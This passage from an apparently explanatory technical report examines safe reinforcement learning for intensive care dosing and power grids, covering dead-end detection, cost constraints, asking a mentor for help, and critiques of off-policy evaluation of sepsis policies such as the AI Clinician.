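$$-Q_D^*(s,a)=p_{\text{dead end}}+p_{\text{death}}+p_{\text{later}}$$

Here $p_{\text{dead end}}$ is the probability that the treatment leads straight to a dead end, $p_{\text{death}}$ is the probability that it leads to immediate death, and $p_{\text{later}}$ is the probability that the patient avoids both for now but dies later despite the best possible care. In a dead end, the value of every treatment is exactly −1. The agent can estimate these values with the same step-by-step corrections it would use for ordinary values, so a recorded death gradually lowers the values of the decisions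 that led to it.

The method then caps the probability $\pi(s,a)$ that a policy chooses the treatment:

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

A treatment that leads to death or a dead end at least 80% of the time can therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time. The invented example below has three states and two doses.

| State | Dose | Recovers | Becomes critical | Enters dead end | Lowest risk of death | Cap |
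|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | Low | 70% | 30% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Unstable | High | 50% | 25% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Critical | Low | 20% | – | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Critical | High | 60% | – | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Dead end | Either | 0% | – | – | 100% | 0% |

The calculation starts at the dead end, where death is certain, and works backwards. In the critical state, the better choice is the high dose, which carries a 40% risk of death. In the unstable state, a low dose leads to the critical state 30% of the time, so its risk is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. A high dose leads to the critical state 25% of the time and to the dead end another 25% of the time, so its risk is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1, or 35%.

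The example also shows two weaknesses of the cap. In the unstable state, the cap allows a policy to give the high dose 65% of the time and the low dose 35% of the time. Even with the best care afterwards, that policy carries a 27% risk of death, compared with 12% for always choosing the low dose. In the critical state, the caps add up to only 80%, so no policy can satisfy both. The caps are therefore more useful as warnings about particular treatments than as a complete rule for choosing one.

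### Dead ends in sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They used four-hour steps, 44 measurements and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. One neural network summarised each patient's history, a second estimated the risk of death, and a third, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, served as a check. They trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for a separate 20% (2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died).

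The researchers raised a red flag when the estimated lowest risk of death exceeded 25% and the estimated best chance of recovery was below 75%. In a true dead end, those figures would be 100% and 0%. They chose looser thresholds to balance missed cases against false alarms. They warn against treating a red flag as an exact mathematical dead end.

Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It also identified 2.7% of these patients as already beyond rescue up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test group included 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so the method judged about eight of those who died and five of those who survived to be beyond rescue at that stage. On these figures, more than a third of the patients it judged beyond rescue survived.

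A persistent flag was much more informative. About 32.6% of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Roughly 92 patients with a flag this long died and 13 survived, a death rate of nearly nine in ten.

Fatemi and colleagues also looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, when doctors also sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given also scored worse than the best five of the 25 options. The researchers suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead ends. They argue that the patients who died were not inherently different from the survivors, because the two groups had similar severity scores until then.

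That argument is weak. Doctors increase these drugs when a patient is getting worse, so a high dose may be a sign of the decline rather than its cause. Patients with similar severity scores may also differ in ways the scores miss. The definition of death is another problem because it includes patients who asked to stop treatment or whom staff took off life support. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain condition, the records will make that condition look like a dead end even if some of those patients could have recovered. The study shows that the method can recognise patients who are likely to die, but not that no treatment would have saved them. It also did not include a test at another hospital or a review of the method's warnings by clinicians.

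Later researchers have adjusted the approach. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates a distribution of outcomes for each treatment, whereas the earlier method estimated only an average. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed learning a boundary between safe and unsafe states because they were concerned that overly cautious agents learn too little.

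### What a limit on expected cost allows

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety separate from reward. Each harm has a cost, and the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping expected total cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}]\le d$$

Limiting expected cost is better than including harm in the reward, because the limit is explicit. But an expected cost is an average, so many small harms can count the same as a few large ones. Suppose a brief episode of low blood pressure has a cost of 1, a death has a cost of 100, and the limit is 1 per patient. The table compares three invented policies.

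| Policy | What happens | Expected cost | Chance of death | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every patient has one brief episode | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| B | One patient in 100 dies; the rest are unharmed | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| C | One patient in 2,000 dies; the rest are unharmed | 0.05 | 0.05% | 100 |

All three policies meet the limit, and A and B have the same expected cost. Among 100 patients, A causes 100 episodes that a nurse can correct in minutes, while B is expected to kill one person. Raising the cost of a death to 10,000 would rule out B, but a death would still count the same as 10,000 brief episodes.

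A chance constraint limits the probability of a particular harm. If the chance of death must be at most 0.1%, A and C pass and B fails, however few minor harms B causes. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ similarly limits the probability of being unable to return. The limit has to suit the scale of use, because a 0.1% chance of death per patient allows an average of ten deaths among 10,000 patients.

A worst-case constraint forbids certain outcomes altogether. If no patient may ever incur a cost above 10, only A passes. In intensive care, a constraint that no patient may ever die would rule out every real policy, including doing nothing, because a very sick patient can die under any treatment. A worst-case constraint becomes workable when engineers list the conditions it must cover. The N-1 rule for power grids, for example, covers the loss of any one component but not two simultaneous failures.

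If engineers know the constraint in advance, they can enforce it with a runtime shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Learning an unknown constraint without breaking it is harder. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the closest existing results require the agent to know a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, to observe the safety costs and to be reset periodically.

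The agent can use that spare room to explore. Suppose usual care has an expected cost of 0.6 against a limit of 1, and an untested treatment could have a cost as high as 100. The agent can then use the untested treatment with probability $p$ as long as $0.6(1-p)+100p\le1$, or for about one patient in 250. The expected cost stays within the limit even if all of those patients die. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that its algorithm, SOOPER, has sublinear regret and satisfies the constraint throughout learning, but this result is also about repeated episodes.

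### Holding back when unsure

R-MAX is optimistic, since it treats whatever it doesn't know as potentially excellent. A pessimistic agent avoids actions it doesn't understand. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analysed such an agent when nobody is available to help. In each round, the agent sees a new case and either commits, which means using a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

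The agent can learn because the reward for committing changes at a limited rate as cases become less familiar. If the reward is 0.5 for a completely familiar case and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance from it, the reward at a distance of 10 is at least −0.5, which limits the possible loss from trying the policy there. The algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar cases and stops committing where evidence shows that it does harm. Its regret is sublinear if the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

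Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary. If extreme cases are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that one decision. But no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every case is far from familiar ones, because committing might be disastrous, while abstaining forgoes any benefit and teaches the agent nothing.

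### Asking for help

An agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it if it has a helper, usually called a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor do its exploring. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control falls to zero and that its expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's from the same position. They don't prove that Mentee is safe overall, because it could still generalise badly and destroy itself when acting alone.

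Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also combines a mentor with Bayesian inference, in which the agent assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates them as it learns. Such inference is often impossible to compute in a complex environment.

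Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian inference. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and let $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding one at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\dots\times\mu_T$$

which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. A safety record of 99.9% per step sounds excellent, but over 1,000 steps the product is only about 37%. The usual guarantee, that average regret goes to zero, is therefore too weak. They require total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

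They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections, and the small risk from each wrong guess accumulates.

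The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also requires what the authors call local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\le L\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, $\lVert s-s'\rVert$ is the distance between two states, and $L$ limits how fast safety can change. The agent asks for help at random times to learn which policy the mentor is following, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever its proposed action is one that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough state, which limits the harm from each mistake.

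The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward in a process with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path. An agent that enters "hell" while its mentor reaches "heaven" keeps accumulating regret, even though it could still meet the definition of asymptotic optimality.

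The catch is how often the agent may have to ask. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the limit on questions over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants, the bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions if one number describes the state. With 38 numbers, as in the sepsis agent described earlier, it is about 838,000, or 84% of decisions, and it falls to 10% only after $10^{78}$ decisions. These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The paper acknowledges that the bound is barely sublinear when many numbers describe the state, and suggests that starting with stored data could greatly improve it.

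### Whether a hospital or a grid meets the assumptions

| Result | Helper | Environment | Hospital | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel: safe return | None | The starting state is safe, and the agent's beliefs about the environment are sound | No; patients arrive ill | Partly; operators can often restore a known layout |
| Cohen and colleagues: traps | None | Danger recurs, there is no "heaven", and the agent rules out no computable environment | Danger recurs, but real agents consider fewer possibilities | Same |
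| Cohen and colleagues: Mentee | Takes over whenever asked, with a policy that the agent considers possible | The agent considers the true environment possible | Partly; staff can take over, but no one can list every possible environment | Only for slow decisions |
| Fatemi and colleagues: cap on treatments | None | The state includes everything relevant, and the values are exact | No; records leave things out | Closer; simulators can generate failures |
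| Learning an unknown constraint | None | The agent knows a safe policy, sees the costs and is reset | Usual care might qualify, but death allows no reset | Only in a simulator |
| Liaw and Plaut: abstaining | None | Doing nothing is safe, and outcomes change gradually | Only if a doctor decides when the agent is silent | No; an overload can get worse |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024, and Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Answers before the agent acts and follows one fixed policy | Similar states need similar actions, and the agent can measure similarity | Partly; there is time to ask, but doctors differ | Only for slow decisions |

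A safe way to do nothing can be hard to find. Leaving a septic patient untreated is dangerous, and the simulated 14-substation network described earlier soon failed when the controller did nothing. An advisory system can make no recommendation and leave the decision to a doctor, but then the doctor acts as the mentor.

Similarity is also hard to judge in both settings. Two patients with nearly identical measurements may need different amounts of fluid if one has heart failure that isn't recorded in the agent's data. On a grid, a small rise in voltage can cross the threshold at which a relay disconnects a generator. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Its authors compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

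A hospital with a four-hour decision cycle has time to consult a senior doctor as the mentor, but doctors on different shifts won't follow one fixed policy. A grid operator could review a planned switching action but couldn't have answered questions during the 24 seconds of the Spanish collapse. Whether people give good answers even when they have time is an empirical question.

The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor's decisions are. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that their grid was in danger, so an agent that matched their decisions perfectly would have had zero regret and still allowed the blackout. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better not to use the agent.

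## Judging a treatment policy from the records of past patients

Training a dosing agent on stored records puts nobody at risk, but testing it with those records is hard. The patients received the doses their doctors chose, and nobody knows what the agent's doses would have done. Researchers try to estimate this with off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to judge another. Most claims that a learned sepsis policy beats doctors depend on these estimates.

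### The AI Clinician's result

The best-known claim concerns the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

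Each record covered up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the measurements into 750 states, and the agent could not distinguish between patients in the same state. The actions were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and the reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, used these counts to build a crude simulation of an intensive care unit, and calculated the best policy within it. They did this 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

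In the test hospitals, the chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the system could improve outcomes but needed prospective trials.

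A rough check suggests that the AI policy's estimated value of 84.5 is implausibly high. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, which gives the doctors a value of 67.2 without discounting. Their reported value of 56.9 is about 15% lower, a gap that discounting could explain. If the same 15% applies to the AI policy, its undiscounted value is 99.8 out of 100, which would mean almost no patients die. Even without discounting, 84.5 implies a mortality below 8%, less than half the actual rate.

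### Reweighting the patients in the records

The estimate came from weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Call a patient's sequence of states and doses a history, $H$. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of that history is

$$P_\pi(H)=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the chance of starting in that state. After that, each step multiplies the chance that the policy picks the dose by the chance that the patient responds in the recorded way. A patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. So when the probability under the new policy $\pi_e$ is divided by the probability under the doctors' policy $\pi_b$, everything cancels except the choices of dose:

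$$w(H)=\frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The new policy's value is its average return, $R(H)$, over the histories it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by $P_{\pi_b}(H)$ turns this into an average over the histories that the doctors produced:

$$V_{\pi_e}=\sum_H P_{\pi_e}(H)R(H)=\sum_H P_{\pi_b}(H)\,w(H)\,R(H)$$

With records of $N$ patients, the ordinary estimate is therefore the first expression below. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

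$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n\qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_n w_nR_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Here are five invented patients with two dosing decisions each. The new policy always picks the same dose in a given state, so a patient's weight is zero if either recorded dose differs from the policy's choice. The reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death.

| Patient | Doctors' probability of the doses given | New policy agrees | Weight | Return |
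|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.5 | Both times | 4 | 100 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.2 | Both times | 10 | 100 |
| C | 0.8 × 0.5 | First time only | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 × 0.4 | Second time only | 0 | 100 |
| E | 0.6 × 0.5 | Neither time | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary estimate is (400 + 1,000) / 5, or 280, although no policy can score above 100. The weighted estimate is 1,400 / 14, or 100. It has some bias, but it always stays within the range of the observed returns. It still depends heavily on one patient. If patient B had died, it would have been 400 / 14, or about 29.

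The doctors' probabilities are estimates, and errors in them multiply with each step. If doctors choose a dose 60% of the time but the model estimates 50%, the weight after 18 such steps is about 27 times too large. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities on sepsis data, and that a simpler method, which looks up the most similar past cases, did better.

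### How few patients are left

If a fixed policy agrees with the doctors with probability $p$ at each of $T$ independent decisions, the expected number of histories that match throughout is $Np^T$. For 10,000 patients, that gives:

| Agreement per decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 778 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 99% | 9,510 | 9,044 | 8,179 |

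If a policy differs from the doctors on only two doses in five, 10,000 records of 20 decisions each will probably not include one patient who received every dose the policy would have chosen.

The problem is nearly as bad in practice, even though real decisions aren't independent (a stable patient, for example, may need no drugs for many steps in a row). Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, but on average only 25 of them had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The fixed policy closest to existing practice, which always picks the doctors' most common action, still left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight.

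The remaining 25 patients are also unusual. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter history contains fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's. This selection can make an absurd policy look good. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, one of the weighted estimators ranked it above all the other policies, including the doctors' own. That estimator kept only the histories of patients who had received neither treatment, most of whom had not needed either.

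The number of non-zero weights is one measure of effective sample size. A stricter measure, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, also accounts for unequal weights. It gives 1.7 for the five invented patients, because B has much more weight than A. A study that reports 79,073 admissions without an effective sample size doesn't show how much of that data its estimate depends on.

The AI Clinician's other evidence, that patients did best when their doses matched its recommendations, has a different weakness. Gottesman and colleagues made the same kind of graph for a policy they had trained themselves, plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose. It had the expected U shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. But policies that recommended random doses or no treatment also produced U shapes, and for vasopressors they couldn't tell the three curves apart. Sicker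 patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good on this graph.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

Confounding occurs when something that affects the doctor's choice also affects the outcome. A larger database would help with small samples, but it would not remove confounding. In this invented example, treatment saves lives in both groups of 500 patients.

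| Patients | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Sicker | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

If the state includes how sick each patient is, an agent can learn to treat everyone. If it doesn't, the agent has only the bottom row, where treatment appears to raise mortality from 20% to 33%. Importance sampling likewise estimates mortality at 20% for never treating and 33% for always treating, when the true figures are 35% and 22.5%. A million records with the same pattern would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the estimates.

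This is one reason the learned policies described earlier recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those policies had severity scores, but a score captures only part of what a doctor notices at the bedside. Zhao calls this the "core identification problem" of acute-care studies. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), the assumption that the data include every confounder probably fails for sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III, because doctors likely used information that the database lacks.

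Assumptions about missing information can change the conclusion. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them, using a cumulative organ-failure score on which lower is better. A standard method gave practically equal scores, 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never. A method that allows for hidden actions gave 62.1 and 68.6, clearly favoring fluids. Both methods used the same patients, and the records don't show which assumptions are right.

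### What the policies told doctors to do

Some critics examined the recommended doses as well as the scores. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, began with a graph from the original study, which showed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the study's 500 models. They asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be better on average.

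The AI Clinician's code was not yet public, so the researchers rebuilt the system from its published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and shortened the time steps to one hour. About 40% of these patients died, which put the value of the doctors' policy at 15 to 20. The best learned policy had a value of 40, implying a mortality of about 30%. Yet for one patient, it recommended no treatment during much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the usual target.

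They blame the evaluation method for part of this. When the agent departs from what doctors did for a very sick patient, that patient's record gets almost no weight in the agent's score, so if the patient died, the death counts against the doctors but not against the agent. They also criticise summarising the records in four-hour steps. When a vasopressor quickly restores low blood pressure, the summary may show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving the drug, and the agent may learn to give it to such patients.

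One patient's case is weak evidence, and the rebuilt system used different patients and time steps from the AI Clinician. The high score for giving no drugs is harder to dismiss because it comes from the original study.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, had the published code, so they could follow the original more closely. Using 20,090 admissions, they simulated with the learned model how patients would fare on the recommended doses. They then chose cases in which the recommended treatment was unusually aggressive or the predicted outcome unusually good, and compared the simulations with the patients' real medical notes.

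One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, but the policy recommended restarting both, with 848 mL of fluid and a substantial vasopressor dose. Her state appeared 632 times in the training data. Doctors had chosen the policy's action only six times, and all six patients survived. They had chosen the most common action, a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. The agent compared 100% with 92% without accounting for the sample sizes. But if the true survival rate were 92% for both actions, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time by chance.

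Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had most rarely taken the action the policy recommended. Doctors had taken that action an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for their usual action. In 99 of these states the usual action included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose. Together the 100 states accounted for about a quarter of the training data.

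The simulated patients also left intensive care in implausible ways. Among those who were discharged and survived, 52.8% were still on vasopressors in their final step, compared with 4.9% in the training data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharge. The discrepancy arose partly because the researchers had cut off long records after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual outcome to the last one, so the model learned that a critically ill patient might suddenly go home. The model also predicted survival in all five simulations for a man who had died with advanced lung cancer, which was not among its variables.

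Jeter and colleagues found that learned policies recommended too little treatment, while Ji and colleagues found that they recommended too much. Both findings can be right, because confounding makes treatment look harmful in states where many patients received it and died, and a few lucky survivors can make any dose look excellent in a rarely observed state.

The advice is also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy on 100 clusters of patient measurements, then repeated the process, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. A doctor has no clinical reason to prefer one starting point over another, yet the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* (Lu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem in a neural-network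 agent, whose policy could change significantly with the input variables, the length of a time step, the reward or the random seed.

### When random doses outscore doctors

Other estimators avoid throwing away most of the patients. Fitted Q-evaluation learns the value of each action under the policy being tested. For every recorded step, it sets the target

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi_e(s'))$$

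where $s'$ is the next recorded state, and refits $Q$ until the values settle. Every step of every patient contributes, even if the doctor later departs from the policy. In exchange, the method has to extrapolate when the policy picks a dose that few patients received. Doubly robust methods combine a value model like this with importance weights.

An easier option is to use the values the agent learned during training, but these are usually far too high. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often the highest partly because its error is positive. Suppose 25 doses each have a true value of 70, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 25 estimates will average about 90.

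Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data to see whether the choice of method matters. They included policies that no hospital would use, such as picking doses at random. On one reward, where higher is better, the doctors' actual average return was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
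| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses score higher than the doctors' decisions and three of the four reinforcement learning algorithms. Under the doubly robust method, giving every patient the maximum dose of both drugs at every step ranks second, behind the deep Q-network. Giving no drugs and following batch-constrained Q-learning are quite different policies, yet both score −4.58, perhaps because the same few patients dominate both estimates.

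Luo and colleagues take such results as a sign that the evaluation is unreliable, which is surely more likely than doctors being worse than chance. They used one dataset and fairly simple models, and found that reinforcement learning may do better in particular groups of patients. But any study can add a random policy and a no-drug policy with almost no extra work, and if either scores higher than the doctors, the study's other scores deserve little trust.

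Researchers still use these methods. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Its confidence interval, computed by resampling those patients 10,000 times, reflects random error but not confounding. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports results from four estimators, including fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust method. Agreement among the four would help rule out errors peculiar to one method, but they all use the same records, so the same confounding can bias all of them.

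### Changing the reward changes the treatment

Some researchers also give the agent points before the end of the record, and the number of points they assign can have odd effects. One reward that Luo and colleagues describe combines blood lactate with the SOFA score, a 24-point measure of organ failure. Survival earns 15 points, each one-point fall in SOFA earns 0.125, and a fall of 1 mmol/L in lactate earns about 1.5. That fall in lactate therefore earns about as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA.

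The reward used for the table above subtracts a risk score between 0 and 1 at every step and a further 1 if the patient dies. Luo and colleagues chose it to keep the focus on mortality, but it also penalises long stays. Before discounting, a patient who spends 18 steps at an average risk of 0.3 and recovers scores −5.4, while one who dies after two steps at a risk of 0.8 gets a better score of −2.6. Since importance sampling tends to favour short histories, the penalty on long stays may have helped the random policy.

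Rewarding only a short-term target can also be dangerous. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that an agent rewarded only for blood pressure might give harmful amounts of vasopressor to reach the target.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares policies trained on three rewards and their combinations. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2% for the policies, against 14.5% for the doctors. Depending on the reward, the researchers could have reported a large improvement on doctors or a dangerous failure.

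A reward can also introduce confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows this with the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The agent chose among six drug strategies for preventing blood clots. The main reward was the patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 0.21%, too small to be useful, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation.

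At first the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard test for hidden confounders suggested that only an extremely strong one could explain this result.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information that preceded treatment, and rewarded the agent only for outcomes better than predicted. Making the same adjustment for early deterioration cut the gain to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard test had missed the problem because it is designed to detect unrecorded causes, and this confounding came from recorded severity in the reward.

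The correction may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but restoring that much would bring the gain back only to about 0.0034. Even the original gain of 0.0101 amounts to roughly 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The study shows that a tiny p-value and a passed confounding test are not enough to establish that a gain is real. It covers only one registry and one kind of treatment, so it doesn't show that every published gain is false. In the same study, reading values directly from the trained agent overstated the estimated gain by 5 to 131 times.

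### Staying close to what doctors do

The AI Clinician's developers responded to reviews of their work with a longer account, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). It checks how well the simulated patients match real ones. Ji and colleagues object that the check compares average lengths of stay, which can match even when the full distributions differ. The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, since Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Aldo Faisal also co-wrote both papers by Gottesman and colleagues, which argue that past records are too valuable to ignore.

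Defenders of offline learning have a good answer to the problem of rare actions, which is to make the agent pessimistic about them. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimated values of actions that are uncommon in the data. For the heart surgery patient, the rare treatment had six survivors out of six, but its true survival rate could plausibly be as low as 61% (the one-sided 95% lower bound). The doctors' usual treatment had 148 out of 161, which gives a lower bound of about 88%, so an agent that compares lower bounds would choose it.

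Others, including Sun and Tang, rule out poorly supported actions. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) proposes this restriction for ventilator settings in Covid-19 patients. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) measures how it affects a policy's estimated value for children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. An unrestricted policy had the best estimated value, −0.18, but disagreed with clinicians on 68% of decisions. Under the strictest support requirement reported, disagreement fell to 9% and the estimated value to −3.56. A policy that imitated the clinicians scored −4.32. Most of the apparent benefit came from the decisions with the least evidence behind them, so it's impossible to tell how much of it was real.

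A narrower task also leaves fewer ways to disagree with doctors. OVISS, for example, advises only on when to start vasopressin, an additional vasopressor.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes using intervals to report the uncertainty when a policy must use unsupported actions. Suppose a policy uses well-supported treatments for 70% of patients, with an estimated survival of 80%, and untested ones for the rest. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 30% might survive, so overall survival could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. If 79% of doctors' patients survive, this interval cannot show that the policy does better.

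None of these remedies deals with confounding. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, each option has 500 cases, so a conservative agent would still learn to withhold treatment. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) tests whether reweighting has made the groups of patients comparable in the AI Clinician's sepsis problem. This check is useful, but it can compare the groups only on recorded characteristics.

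The defenders' other main argument is external validation, which means testing a policy on data from elsewhere. The AI Clinician was tested on data from 128 hospitals not used in its training, a strong test by the standards of the field. This is good evidence that the result was not peculiar to one Boston hospital. But doctors everywhere give more drugs to sicker patients, so the same bias can reappear at every site and look like a successful replication. Jeter and colleagues also questioned how the test patients had been selected. The outcome measure differed too, because the test data recorded deaths in hospital rather than deaths within 90 days.

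Some recent external tests are only partly external. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) moved two agents from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV without retraining, and the gap between them widened. On an audit in which lower is better, the older design scored 0.10 and the new one 0.01, a difference the study attributes to the older agent's reliance on correlations with past doses. The result is useful, but both databases come from the same Boston hospital and their years overlap.

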